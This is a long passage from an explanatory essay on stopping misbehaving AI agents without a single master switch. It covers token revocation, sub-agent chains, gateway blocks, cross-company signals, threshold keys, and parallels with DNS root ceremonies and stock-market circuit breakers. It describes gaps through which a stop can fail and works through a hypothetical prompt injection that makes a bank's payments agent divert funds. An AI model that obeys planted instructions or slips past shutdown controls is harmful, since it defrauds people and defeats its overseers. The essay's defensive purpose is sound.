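The narrowest stop ends one session (a single conversation or task). TechTarget distinguishes a session quarantine, which suspends one task or queue of transactions, from a hard stop, which closes the agent's network connections and revokes its keys. Staff can lift a quarantine once they fix the problem, so they can reasonably impose one on weaker evidence than a hard stop needs.

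By the time someone ends an agent's session, some of its work may have moved outside that session. An agent can put a job in another company's queue, reserve funds or start a second agent. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the two main protocols agents use to call tools and one another treat a cancellation as a request. A reply that accepts the request doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

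### Revoking a token

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program use another service on somebody's behalf. The program receives a token, a string of characters that stands for the permission. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) define how to cancel one:

1. The program sends the token to the server that issued it, along with the program's own credentials.
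2. The server checks those credentials, and checks that it issued the token to this program.
3. It invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, other tokens that rest on the same permission.
4. Services that accept such tokens begin to refuse this one, some perhaps later than others while the news spreads.

The second step makes the stop role-scoped because it prevents a program from revoking another program's token. Lodderstedt and colleagues also consider an attacker who has obtained both a token and the credentials of the program that holds it. They note that the attacker would do far more damage by using the token than by revoking it. A revoked token is worthless to everyone, including the attacker, and the owner only has to ask for permission again.

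In this procedure, the program gives up its own token, which is reasonable when somebody uninstalls an app, but a bank can't rely on a misbehaving agent to do so. The standard also lets the issuing server invalidate tokens on its own in response to a threat, and whoever granted the permission can withdraw it. The bank should use one of these two methods for an agent.

How soon the agent stops depends on the kind of token. Many programs use a refresh token to get a series of access tokens, which they present to services. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token may keep working if the server can't revoke access tokens. Some access tokens are self-contained, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. The service then won't be notified of a revocation unless someone has built a separate channel to report it.

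The reply can also mislead. The server reports success whether it revoked the token or the token was already invalid, since nobody can use the token in either case. A staff member who pastes in the wrong string will get the same reply as one who has stopped the agent.

Okta, which sells identity systems, says on its support site that its kill switch for AI agents is entirely manual. To stop an agent from obtaining new tokens, an administrator must disable the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. An administrator who forgets one of these in an emergency may leave the agent able to renew its access. Disabling the server also stops any other agents that use it from getting tokens.

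### Credentials that lapse

An issuer can make an agent's credentials expire quickly, so that the agent must keep renewing them. To stop the agent, the issuer refuses the next renewal. The issuer doesn't have to deliver a revocation, so this works even with services that never check for one.

If tokens last ten minutes and the agent renews them every five, it can keep acting for five to ten minutes after the bank decides to stop it. Shorter tokens involve the same trade-off as shorter chip licences, but a failure affects fewer systems. If the bank's issuer fails, the bank's agents stop while the hospital's keep running.

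Ten minutes may still be far too long for an agent that moves money. Expiry works better as a backup to a faster method, ensuring that a stop eventually takes effect.

### Chains of sub-agents

An agent can hand part of its work to sub-agents, each with its own credential. The simplest way to stop them all is to derive every sub-agent's credential from its parent's, so that cancelling the parent's credential also cancels theirs.

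Zhu and Wang show how a shutdown can do both too little and too much. In their example, one worker program serves two principals, A and B. Acting for A, it puts a message in another company's queue and reserves something there. A's staff then cancel the task, revoke the original token and confirm that the local program has exited. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue and another machine can still complete the reservation. Deleting the worker and everything beneath it would stop work that B had properly authorised, while leaving the worker alone might let it finish A's work under B's authority.

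The solution keeps a record of whose permission each piece of work relies on. To shut A down, a coordinator first stops anyone from issuing new permissions in A's name. Each service then sets up a "fence" at the point where an action becomes final and refuses later actions that depend on A. The service then reports what it accepted before the fence, and the coordinator checks every message one service sent against what another received. Work can continue only if B's permission is enough for it.

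The coordinator gives one of three verdicts: A's authority can cause no further actions, it still can, or it is unknown whether it can. A timeout never counts as success. If a service doesn't report what it has accepted, the coordinator can't give the first verdict.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, three runs without fences accepted a late action, while four runs with fences rejected it. Zhu and Wang ran these small trials on their own software, without any outside services, so the results show that the logic works but not that companies would adopt it. The method also can't reverse anything a service accepted before its fence was in place.

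Revoking an agent's authority also raises a legal problem. Under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by the agent's later deals with someone who didn't know the authority had ended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary notice can't keep up with an AI agent that deals with many parties at machine speed. It proposes that every agent act under contracts that a computer can check. On both sides of a deal, a program called a legal interlock examines each act before it goes ahead. When the owner revokes an agent's authority, the system cancels every credential derived from it and notifies the other parties' interlocks, which refuse further business with the agent.

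A party that has not learned that the agent's authority has ended will still stop relying on its credential when it expires, so the expiry date limits the owner's exposure. The system records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, and the contract can settle who bears any losses between those times. The contract can also provide for a warning period, or for narrowing the agent's powers if stopping it would cause too much loss.

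Blycha and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they accept that it can't prevent someone from running an open-weight model on unregistered hardware. The only check on such an agent would be that parties requiring registration could refuse to deal with it. This requirement is also dangerous because, although each owner would control its agents' live status, a state could strike an agent off the register and eventually get every participating company to refuse it. If most of the economy took part, control of the register would be close to a universal switch.

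### Blocking at the receiving service

A service that receives an agent's requests can refuse them whatever state the agent is in. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch does this at the model proxy, a gateway that passes requests from a company's agents to a language model. According to the product manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the customer applies two policies to each proxy, one to flag suspicious behaviour and one to block agents. Both policies read the agent's identity from its signed token, so that the second blocks the same agent the first flagged. An agent is blocked only after a person has reviewed the case, and its access can be restored from the same console.

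MuleSoft promises more in its marketing than in its manual. In a post announcing the product, MuleSoft claims that once an operator quarantines an agent, no proxy in the system will route its traffic, and that a restore returns it to exactly its earlier state. According to the manual, the block works only on proxies where the customer has applied the kill-switch policy, and MuleSoft supports the feature only on gateways that customers run themselves. A quarantined agent could keep working through a proxy where the customer forgot to apply the policy. A detection policy without any rules lets everything through, and by default the software waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent and problem.

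The product's stop for a whole customer account has a far wider scope than its other stops. Under least privilege, a company might let any duty officer stop a session but require two people to stop the account.

### Signals between organisations

Services outside the company may also need notice of a stop. The OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity, has published a common format for such messages, the Shared Signals Framework. A companion specification, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events that the messages can report. These include the end of a session, a changed or revoked credential, and a move between low, medium and high risk for a user, device or session. The specification covers robotic users as well as human ones.

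These messages carry information across a trust boundary, and the recipient chooses whether to cut off access, reduce it or do nothing. According to Tulshibagwale (2025), whose company SGNL sells products in this field, senders and receivers also negotiate which events they will exchange. This closely fits the consent part of the principle. The bank reports that its agent's session is over, and the payment network applies its own rule.

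A consent-based system can become a shared shutdown mechanism again if recipients automate their responses too broadly. If hundreds of companies automatically cut off any agent that one security firm rates as high-risk, that firm, or anyone who broke into it, could stop agents at all of them. Recipients can reduce this danger by accepting automatic stops only from the organisation that issued the agent's identity and having staff review warnings from anyone else.

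Products still differ in which events they support. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products to work together, but it doesn't require them to support every event it describes. A bank would need to find out before an emergency which messages its partners can act on.

### Isolation from outside the host

The methods above can fail if the agent takes over the machine it runs on, as OpenAI's agents did in July. One answer is to enforce the stop from separate hardware. In October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described Sentry, software that runs on a processor beside the server and handles its network traffic. In NVIDIA's design, this processor sits on the agent's only path to its model. Sentry reads the agent's requests, checks them against the owner's policies and inspects the memory of the environment the agent runs in. NVIDIA says that Sentry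 can contain an agent within milliseconds and that the agent can't reach Sentry.

Both claims come from the maker. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) notes that Sentry belongs to a reference design and needs supported hardware, so most agents now in use will not have it. Sentry has to decrypt an agent's traffic to inspect it, which makes it a valuable target for anyone who wants to read that traffic. It can only isolate what runs on machines that have it, so a copy of the agent in another data centre without Sentry would keep running.

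Sentry is consistent with NVIDIA's 2025 campaign against kill switches in its chips, because the organisation that uses the agents sets the limits and no outside party can withhold a licence from it. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* accordingly calls Sentry a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

### The stop button in EU law

The EU AI Act similarly divides responsibility for stopping an AI system between its supplier and the organisation using it. Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

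Safe states differ between systems. For the triage assistant, it might mean showing the last ranking with a clear warning that it is out of date and telling nurses to take over. A blank screen would also stop the software, but it could leave patients worse off.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

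The Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients and safety components in the electricity supply, so it covers the hospital's assistant and perhaps the grid operator's agent. It also includes software for assessing people's creditworthiness, but not software for releasing payments, so the bank's agent would probably fall outside Article 14. The bank would then have to provide a stop for other reasons.

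### The payments agent misbehaves

Suppose a criminal sends the bank an invoice with hidden text that leads the payments agent to send suppliers' money to the criminal's account. Starting at 14:00, the agent submits six false transfers a minute across several sessions. Its tokens are self-contained and last ten minutes. These figures are invented.

At 14:05 a clerk notices an unfamiliar account number and ends her session, which stops her batch of payments. The agent's other sessions continue because she can't stop them, so she calls the duty officer.

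At 14:07 the duty officer orders the bank's payment system to refuse all transfers from the agent. She does this first because transfers become final there. If she had only revoked the agent's tokens, they might have worked for another ten minutes, long enough for 60 more transfers. If she had isolated the agent's machine, transfers already waiting in the payment system's queue would still have gone out.

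At 14:08 she revokes the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. One sub-agent, which checks recipients against sanctions lists, also works for the lending department. For that one, she cancels only the authority it had from the payments agent, so its checks for the lending department continue under separate authority.

At 14:10 she blocks the agent at the bank's model gateway and isolates its machine, keeping the memory and logs for investigators. For the three minutes before that, the agent could plan payments but not make them. She would have isolated the machine sooner if the agent had been deleting records or breaking into other systems.

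By now the agent has submitted 42 false transfers. The payment network has completed 30 and is due to settle the other 12 at 14:30. At 14:12 the bank tells the network that the agent's session is over and lists the transfers. The network verifies that the message came from the bank and concerns the bank's own agent, then pauses settlement of those 12 under a rule that both had agreed in advance. No kill switch can recover the 30 completed transfers, so the bank has to ask the receiving banks to return the money.

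The hospital's assistant keeps running throughout, even though it shares a model and a cloud provider with the payments agent. Every command so far has named an identity that the bank issued, and the hospital's systems don't accept commands from the bank. The grid operator's agent keeps running on Cloud B for the same reason.

If nobody at the bank had answered the phone, others could have stepped in. The payment network could have refused the agent's transfers, or all of the bank's transfers if it couldn't tell which were the agent's. The developer could have suspended the bank's account, which would have stopped the bank's other agents as well, though the payments agent's harness might have switched to another model. Cloud A could have shut down the bank's machines, along with any other services they ran, and the bank's regulator could have ordered the bank to act. Each of these stops would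 have disrupted the bank more than its own did, but none would have affected the hospital or the grid.

The developer could still affect the hospital, the bank and the grid operator. If its engineers found that the same hidden text diverts every agent built on the model, they could block that text, warn customers and let the hospital decide whether its assistant should keep reading outside documents. Withdrawing the model would also be within the developer's role, but all three organizations would lose their agents.

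The bank restarts the agent the next day. TechTarget advises restoring the last configuration known to work and completing the investigation before a financial agent regains access. The bank does both, issues new credentials and caps the agent at ten transfers an hour for the first week. A risk manager who took no part in the shutdown must approve the restart. The payment network then decides separately when to accept the agent's transfers again.

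## Stopping many systems without one master switch

The bank could stop its payments agent within minutes because it ran the agent, someone answered the phone, and no one there wanted the agent to continue. The case for scoped shutdown is weaker when an agent is active at many companies and some of them are slow, unwilling or badly prepared.

### Objections to scoped shutdown

Every boundary between companies adds delay. If an agent is active at four companies, each needs 15 minutes to check a report and act on it, and each warns the next only after it has acted, the last company finishes after an hour. If the first to notice warns the others immediately, all four can finish in about 15 minutes. The shutdown still isn't complete until the slowest company acts, and an agent that can choose where to work will last longest there. A universal switch would avoid the repeated checks, but someone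 would still have to decide to use it, and would probably take longer to decide because more was at stake.

An owner may also refuse to stop its system. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would lose them money and competitive position. If tool providers and cloud hosts will cut off a dangerous agent anyway, its owner gains little by refusing, and a regulator can order that one company to act. These measures work poorly against an owner who runs an open-weight model on its own machines in a country that protects it. Others can block the agent's traffic but can't stop the agent, so it can still attack anyone who hasn't blocked it. A universal switch would also fail here unless the owner's machines contained a receiver that the owner could not remove.

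Sometimes it is unclear who is responsible for an agent. A contractor might set up an agent for the hospital and then leave. The hospital assumes that the contractor runs it, while the cloud company sees only an account that somebody pays for. Giving several parties the power to stop an agent closes most such gaps. For example, a contract could let the cloud company stop any agent that nobody claims within an hour. These overlapping powers don't help when an agent splits its work so finely that each company sees only a harmless piece, much as each exchange saw only part of Knight Capital's orders. Someone then has to combine the evidence before anyone knows there is something to stop.

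The most practical objection is that many small switches will be badly guarded and rarely tested. ITPro reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The result suggests that most owners don't know whether they could stop an agent, although an untested switch may still work and Kiteworks sells security products.

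Unreliable switches matter most when an agent has spread. If it is active at ten companies and each company's switch works 90% of the time, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An equally reliable shared switch would stop all ten 90% of the time. If each company added a second, independent way to stop the agent that also worked 90% of the time, each company's chance of stopping it would rise to 99%, and the chance of stopping it at all ten would rise to about 90%. Scoped shutdown can therefore match the shared switch, but only if every company pays for two methods and tests both. Small firms may buy both methods from the same supplier, and a fault in that supplier's software could then disable both.

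### Warnings in place of commands

A company can report that it has stopped its own agent, and it can also send others a signed warning of an attack. Each recipient can check the evidence before deciding whether to stop anything.

The warning should therefore contain details that recipients can look up in their own records, such as the times of the attack, the network addresses involved and the identity the agent used. It can also include a fingerprint of each stolen credential, which is a short code computed from the credential without revealing it. A developer could compute codes in the same way for strings in its agents' files and look for a match.

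Such warnings would help a victim that can't identify the attacking model, which was Hugging Face's problem in July. But a dishonest developer could ignore the match, and nobody would receive the warning if the attacker were an open-weight model running on a criminal's computer.

A forged warning does less harm than a forged command because it has to pass more checks. The recipient first verifies the signature, which stops attackers who don't have a real sender's key. An attacker who has stolen one still has to supply evidence that matches the recipient's logs. Suppose such an attacker warns twenty companies, and each has an independent 10% chance of being fooled. On average, two would stop a system that they should have left running, whereas a forged command that they had to obey would stop the systems at all twenty. The chance that the warning fools all twenty is 0.1²⁰, or practically zero.

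Automatically obeying every signed warning would remove this protection and recreate a universal switch, as with the security firm's risk ratings. If any of five firms could trigger it, an attacker would need only the least protected of their keys.

Automation is still useful for small, reversible steps. A recipient could automatically hold the named agent's payments for ten minutes while staff review the evidence, and require a person to approve any longer or broader restriction. Recipients should also distinguish first-hand evidence from other companies' reactions. If the bank stops an agent because of one warning, and the grid operator then stops its own because the bank did, a third company may mistake the two shutdowns for independent confirmations, even though both resulted from a single warning that may have been forged.

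A small hospital may have no one who can assess a warning overnight. It could pay a security firm to decide for it, but if hundreds of hospitals hire the same firm, the danger of a single master switch returns.

### Contacts, deadlines and drills

Companies can remove much of the delay by agreeing on procedures before an emergency. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". The agreement needs to specify who will answer warnings at any hour, how quickly they must acknowledge one, and when they must say whether they have stopped the agent, restricted it or declined to act. If a company misses a deadline, the sender of the warning can contact the company's cloud host or regulator.

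US financial markets have an arrangement like this for market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a steep fall in prices. The exchanges reviewed the four halts of March 2020 in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Before each halt, as prices approached the level that would trigger it, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call and emailed contacts at other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses. The call stayed open until every share could trade again.

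The call was also part of the mechanism, because the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which trades futures contracts on share indexes, did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff heard the announcement on the call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Some 4,400 contracts changed hands during those delays, a measurable drawback of letting a separate organisation carry out its own stop. The CME let all of those trades stand.

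The exchanges rehearse halts four times a year, and each must take part at least twice. While preparing a 2019 drill for reopening after a full-day halt, they discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways. They also found that a shared data system would have rejected some closing prices on the day of the halt. They corrected both problems in March 2020, the month of the real halts. Companies that run AI agents could use similar drills to check whether their restart plans are compatible.

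Even so, brokers and traders were unsure what to do at the first halt because exchanges had different rules on submitting and cancelling orders. There were several halts in ten days, and they managed better after the first. AI companies may not get such frequent practice from real emergencies, so their drills need to include the customers who would lose service.

### Requiring three keys out of five

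Warnings and agreements may not be enough if a severe attack is coming from many systems and nobody can identify the source. For that rare case, governments and companies could agree on a shutdown order covering many systems that requires threshold authorisation. For example, five organisations could each hold a key, and an order would be valid only if at least three signed it. The order would go to owners who had agreed in advance to carry it out with their own switches.

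If a shutdown requires any three of five key holders, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised by theft, bribery or threats, the chance of misuse is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key holder. There are ten ways to choose three holders from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances for four and five gives 0.116%.

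A genuine stop fails if too few holders can sign. If each has a 10% chance of being unreachable, the chance that at least three are unreachable is about 0.9%. A single holder would be unreachable 10% of the time. The number of signatures required makes a large difference to both risks:

| Signatures required from five holders | Chance of misuse | Chance that a needed stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
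| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders is a reasonable balance because an attacker has to compromise three to force a stop and disable three to prevent one. But the low figures depend on the holders failing independently. If all five use the same signing software, one flaw could expose every key. A 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the chance of misuse from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If the holders also share a communications network, a 2% chance of an outage that cuts off all five would make a needed stop fail nearly 3% of the time.

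A government that can compel three of the five holders can order a wide stop by itself, or prevent one by forbidding those three to sign. No government should therefore have power over more than two holders, which requires spreading the five across at least three countries. The holders should also use different software and separate sources of evidence.

### The DNS root key ceremonies

The internet already protects one shared key in roughly this way. The Domain Name System (DNS) converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers. These signatures form a chain that ends at a single key for the root, the top-level directory mentioned in ICANN's reply to Ukraine. ICANN manages this key through a function called IANA. If the root's signatures became invalid, a computer that checks signatures could fail to find any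 website, even though the key isn't a kill switch.

IANA's staff use the root key at a ceremony, usually held four times a year:

1. A month or two earlier, the company Verisign prepares a file of the working keys that will sign the root directory during the next quarter and sends it to IANA, as CircleID's *Verisign's role in securing the DNS through key signing ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. The administrator and at least three crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community, meet at a secure site. Staff may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room alone.
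3. They open the deposit boxes that hold the officers' credentials. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires two physical keys for each box, the officer's own and one that the administrator holds.
4. The officers activate the device that stores the root key. It is never connected to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025).
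5. The device signs the working keys while cameras record the room and witnesses watch.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate the device. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign. Under the assumptions used above, a three-of-seven rule has a 0.4% chance of misuse and a 0.02% chance of failing because officers are unreachable. It favours availability more than three of five does, which suits the root key because somebody has to sign every quarter. It also suits the root key because the locked rooms and the administrator's key add protection that the calculation leaves out.

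The arrangement survived a long disruption. A ceremony normally signs the working keys for one quarter, but IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the one in April 2020 covered three quarters. The next was held in February 2021, almost ten months later. Signing ahead let IANA avoid gathering people during the pandemic. The holders of a shutdown key could not safely do this, because anyone who stole a stop order signed in advance could use it.

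Adding officers would not remove the root key's other weaknesses. Both secure sites are in the United States, in Virginia and California (Filip, 2023, *Root Zone KSK ceremony*), so an American court might be able to halt the ceremonies whatever the officers' nationalities. Shared hardware has also caused a problem. IANA generated a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because the devices protecting it had reached the end of the manufacturer's support. It then bought devices from another supplier and generated a replacement in 2024 (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

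Putting that replacement into use took more than two years. ICANN published it in January 2025 so that computers could learn to trust it, and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says the change went to plan, although ICANN was investigating reports that some systems were affected. ICANN is due to revoke the old key in January 2027. It had delayed the only previous change by a year because some computers did not seem ready. An emergency replacement could be faster, but threshold authorisation does not help thousands of receivers replace a shared key after a theft.

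A quarterly ceremony with weeks of preparation, like the one for the DNS root key, would be too slow to stop an attack that unfolds in minutes. Holders of a shutdown key would need to sign remotely, which would give up the protection of offline devices in guarded rooms. They could still belong to separate organisations, keep a public record and practise the procedure. Practice matters even for a scripted event. In LACNIC's *DNS root key signing*, an officer writes that the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, was the first in two years without an exception to the script.

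### Market-wide trading halts

Stock markets are a useful test of whether a wide stop always does more harm than good, as the costs described so far might suggest. Their circuit breakers halt trading in the shares of thousands of unrelated companies at once, including companies that have done nothing wrong.

American exchanges introduced these halts after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. They were first used on October 27, 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% triggered a 30-minute halt. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later a second trigger, at about 7%, closed the market for the day. Exchanges and regulators concluded that the limits were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

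After several revisions, the rules now use the S&P 500 index. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The smaller falls can each cause only one halt a day and have no effect after 3:25 p.m. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as fear of the pandemic spread:

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began (Eastern Time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
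|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but trading restarted in good order. All the shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and rapid price swings soon subsided. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members were exchanges judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without a halt.

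China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. Under rules that took effect at the start of 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move ended it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the market closed early on January 4 and again on January 7, when it traded for only 13 minutes. Regulators suspended the mechanism that night. Their spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that it was the main cause of the slump but said its harm outweighed its benefit.

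Analysts told Fortune that the limits were too low and too close together, the same faults that American regulators had found in 1997. After a Chinese halt, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as it reopened. The equivalent American gap is six points. If China's rules had applied in New York in March 2020 and prices had followed the same path, trading would have ended early on all four days.

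### Whether a halt speeds up selling

Economists call the suspected tendency of circuit breakers to bring on trading halts the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt sell early, while they still can, and their selling helps to bring it on. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the circuit breaker, prices moved more sharply and trading surged as prices neared the limit, which made a halt more likely. The paper's data supported these predictions. The model also implies that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

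Most research on the US trading halts of 2020 found little sign of panic beforehand. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues also report less trading and more stability near the limit in most of the events they studied. The MWCB Working Group argued that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the limits. On March 16, for example, the index came within a percentage point of the 13% limit but did not reach it. But four halts are a small sample, and three began within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to build.

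*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares, and the study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, was more doubtful, and asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to pause so often during a major economic shock.

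The evidence from China is less favourable. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility, though other researchers have found no magnet effect in the Chinese data. Together, the studies suggest that the effect depends on the rules and the investors, and that a halt doesn't inevitably provoke a rush. Designers may also be able to reduce the risk. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by the size of price swings attracted prices less than one triggered by a fixed price level.

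### Features that made the halts tolerable

Everyone in the American market knew beforehand what would cause a halt and when it would end. The trigger was a public number that officials could not reinterpret, and an attacker would need enormous sums to move it by 7%. No comparable number measures danger from AI systems. If the trigger were a count of reported incidents, an attacker could file false reports to cause a stop or stay just below the limit to avoid one. People would have to judge the evidence before a wide stop for AI, so threshold authorisation matters more there than in share trading.

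A brief spike can set off even a good trigger by mistake. South Korea's exchange halts trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8%, but only if the fall lasts for a minute, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). A similar wait before stopping many AI systems would give the key holders time to withdraw a mistaken order. The Korean halts also don't cover every market, since American funds that hold Korean shares can go on trading while Seoul is closed.

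Automatic restart protected traders from officials who might have kept the market shut, but for AI it could let an attack resume. Under a safer rule, the shutdown order would lapse after a few hours unless three of the five holders signed again, and each owner would check its own system before restarting it. The bank could then restart its system before the grid operator did, and thousands of customers would be less likely to reconnect at once.

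A rule that people tolerate can still trigger too often. South Korea's stock-trading halt on July 29, 2026 was the eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and UA.News describes another in October. If key holders ordered AI shutdowns that often, customers would soon learn to evade them.

Above all, investors can usually do without a stock market for 15 minutes. It closes every night and every weekend, so they are used to waiting, and on some exchanges they could enter or cancel orders during the halts. The hospital's triage assistant works through the night, and patients keep arriving while it is off. The hospital could tolerate a wide stop modelled on the American halts only if the order exempted its assistant or nurses had practised ranking patients without it.
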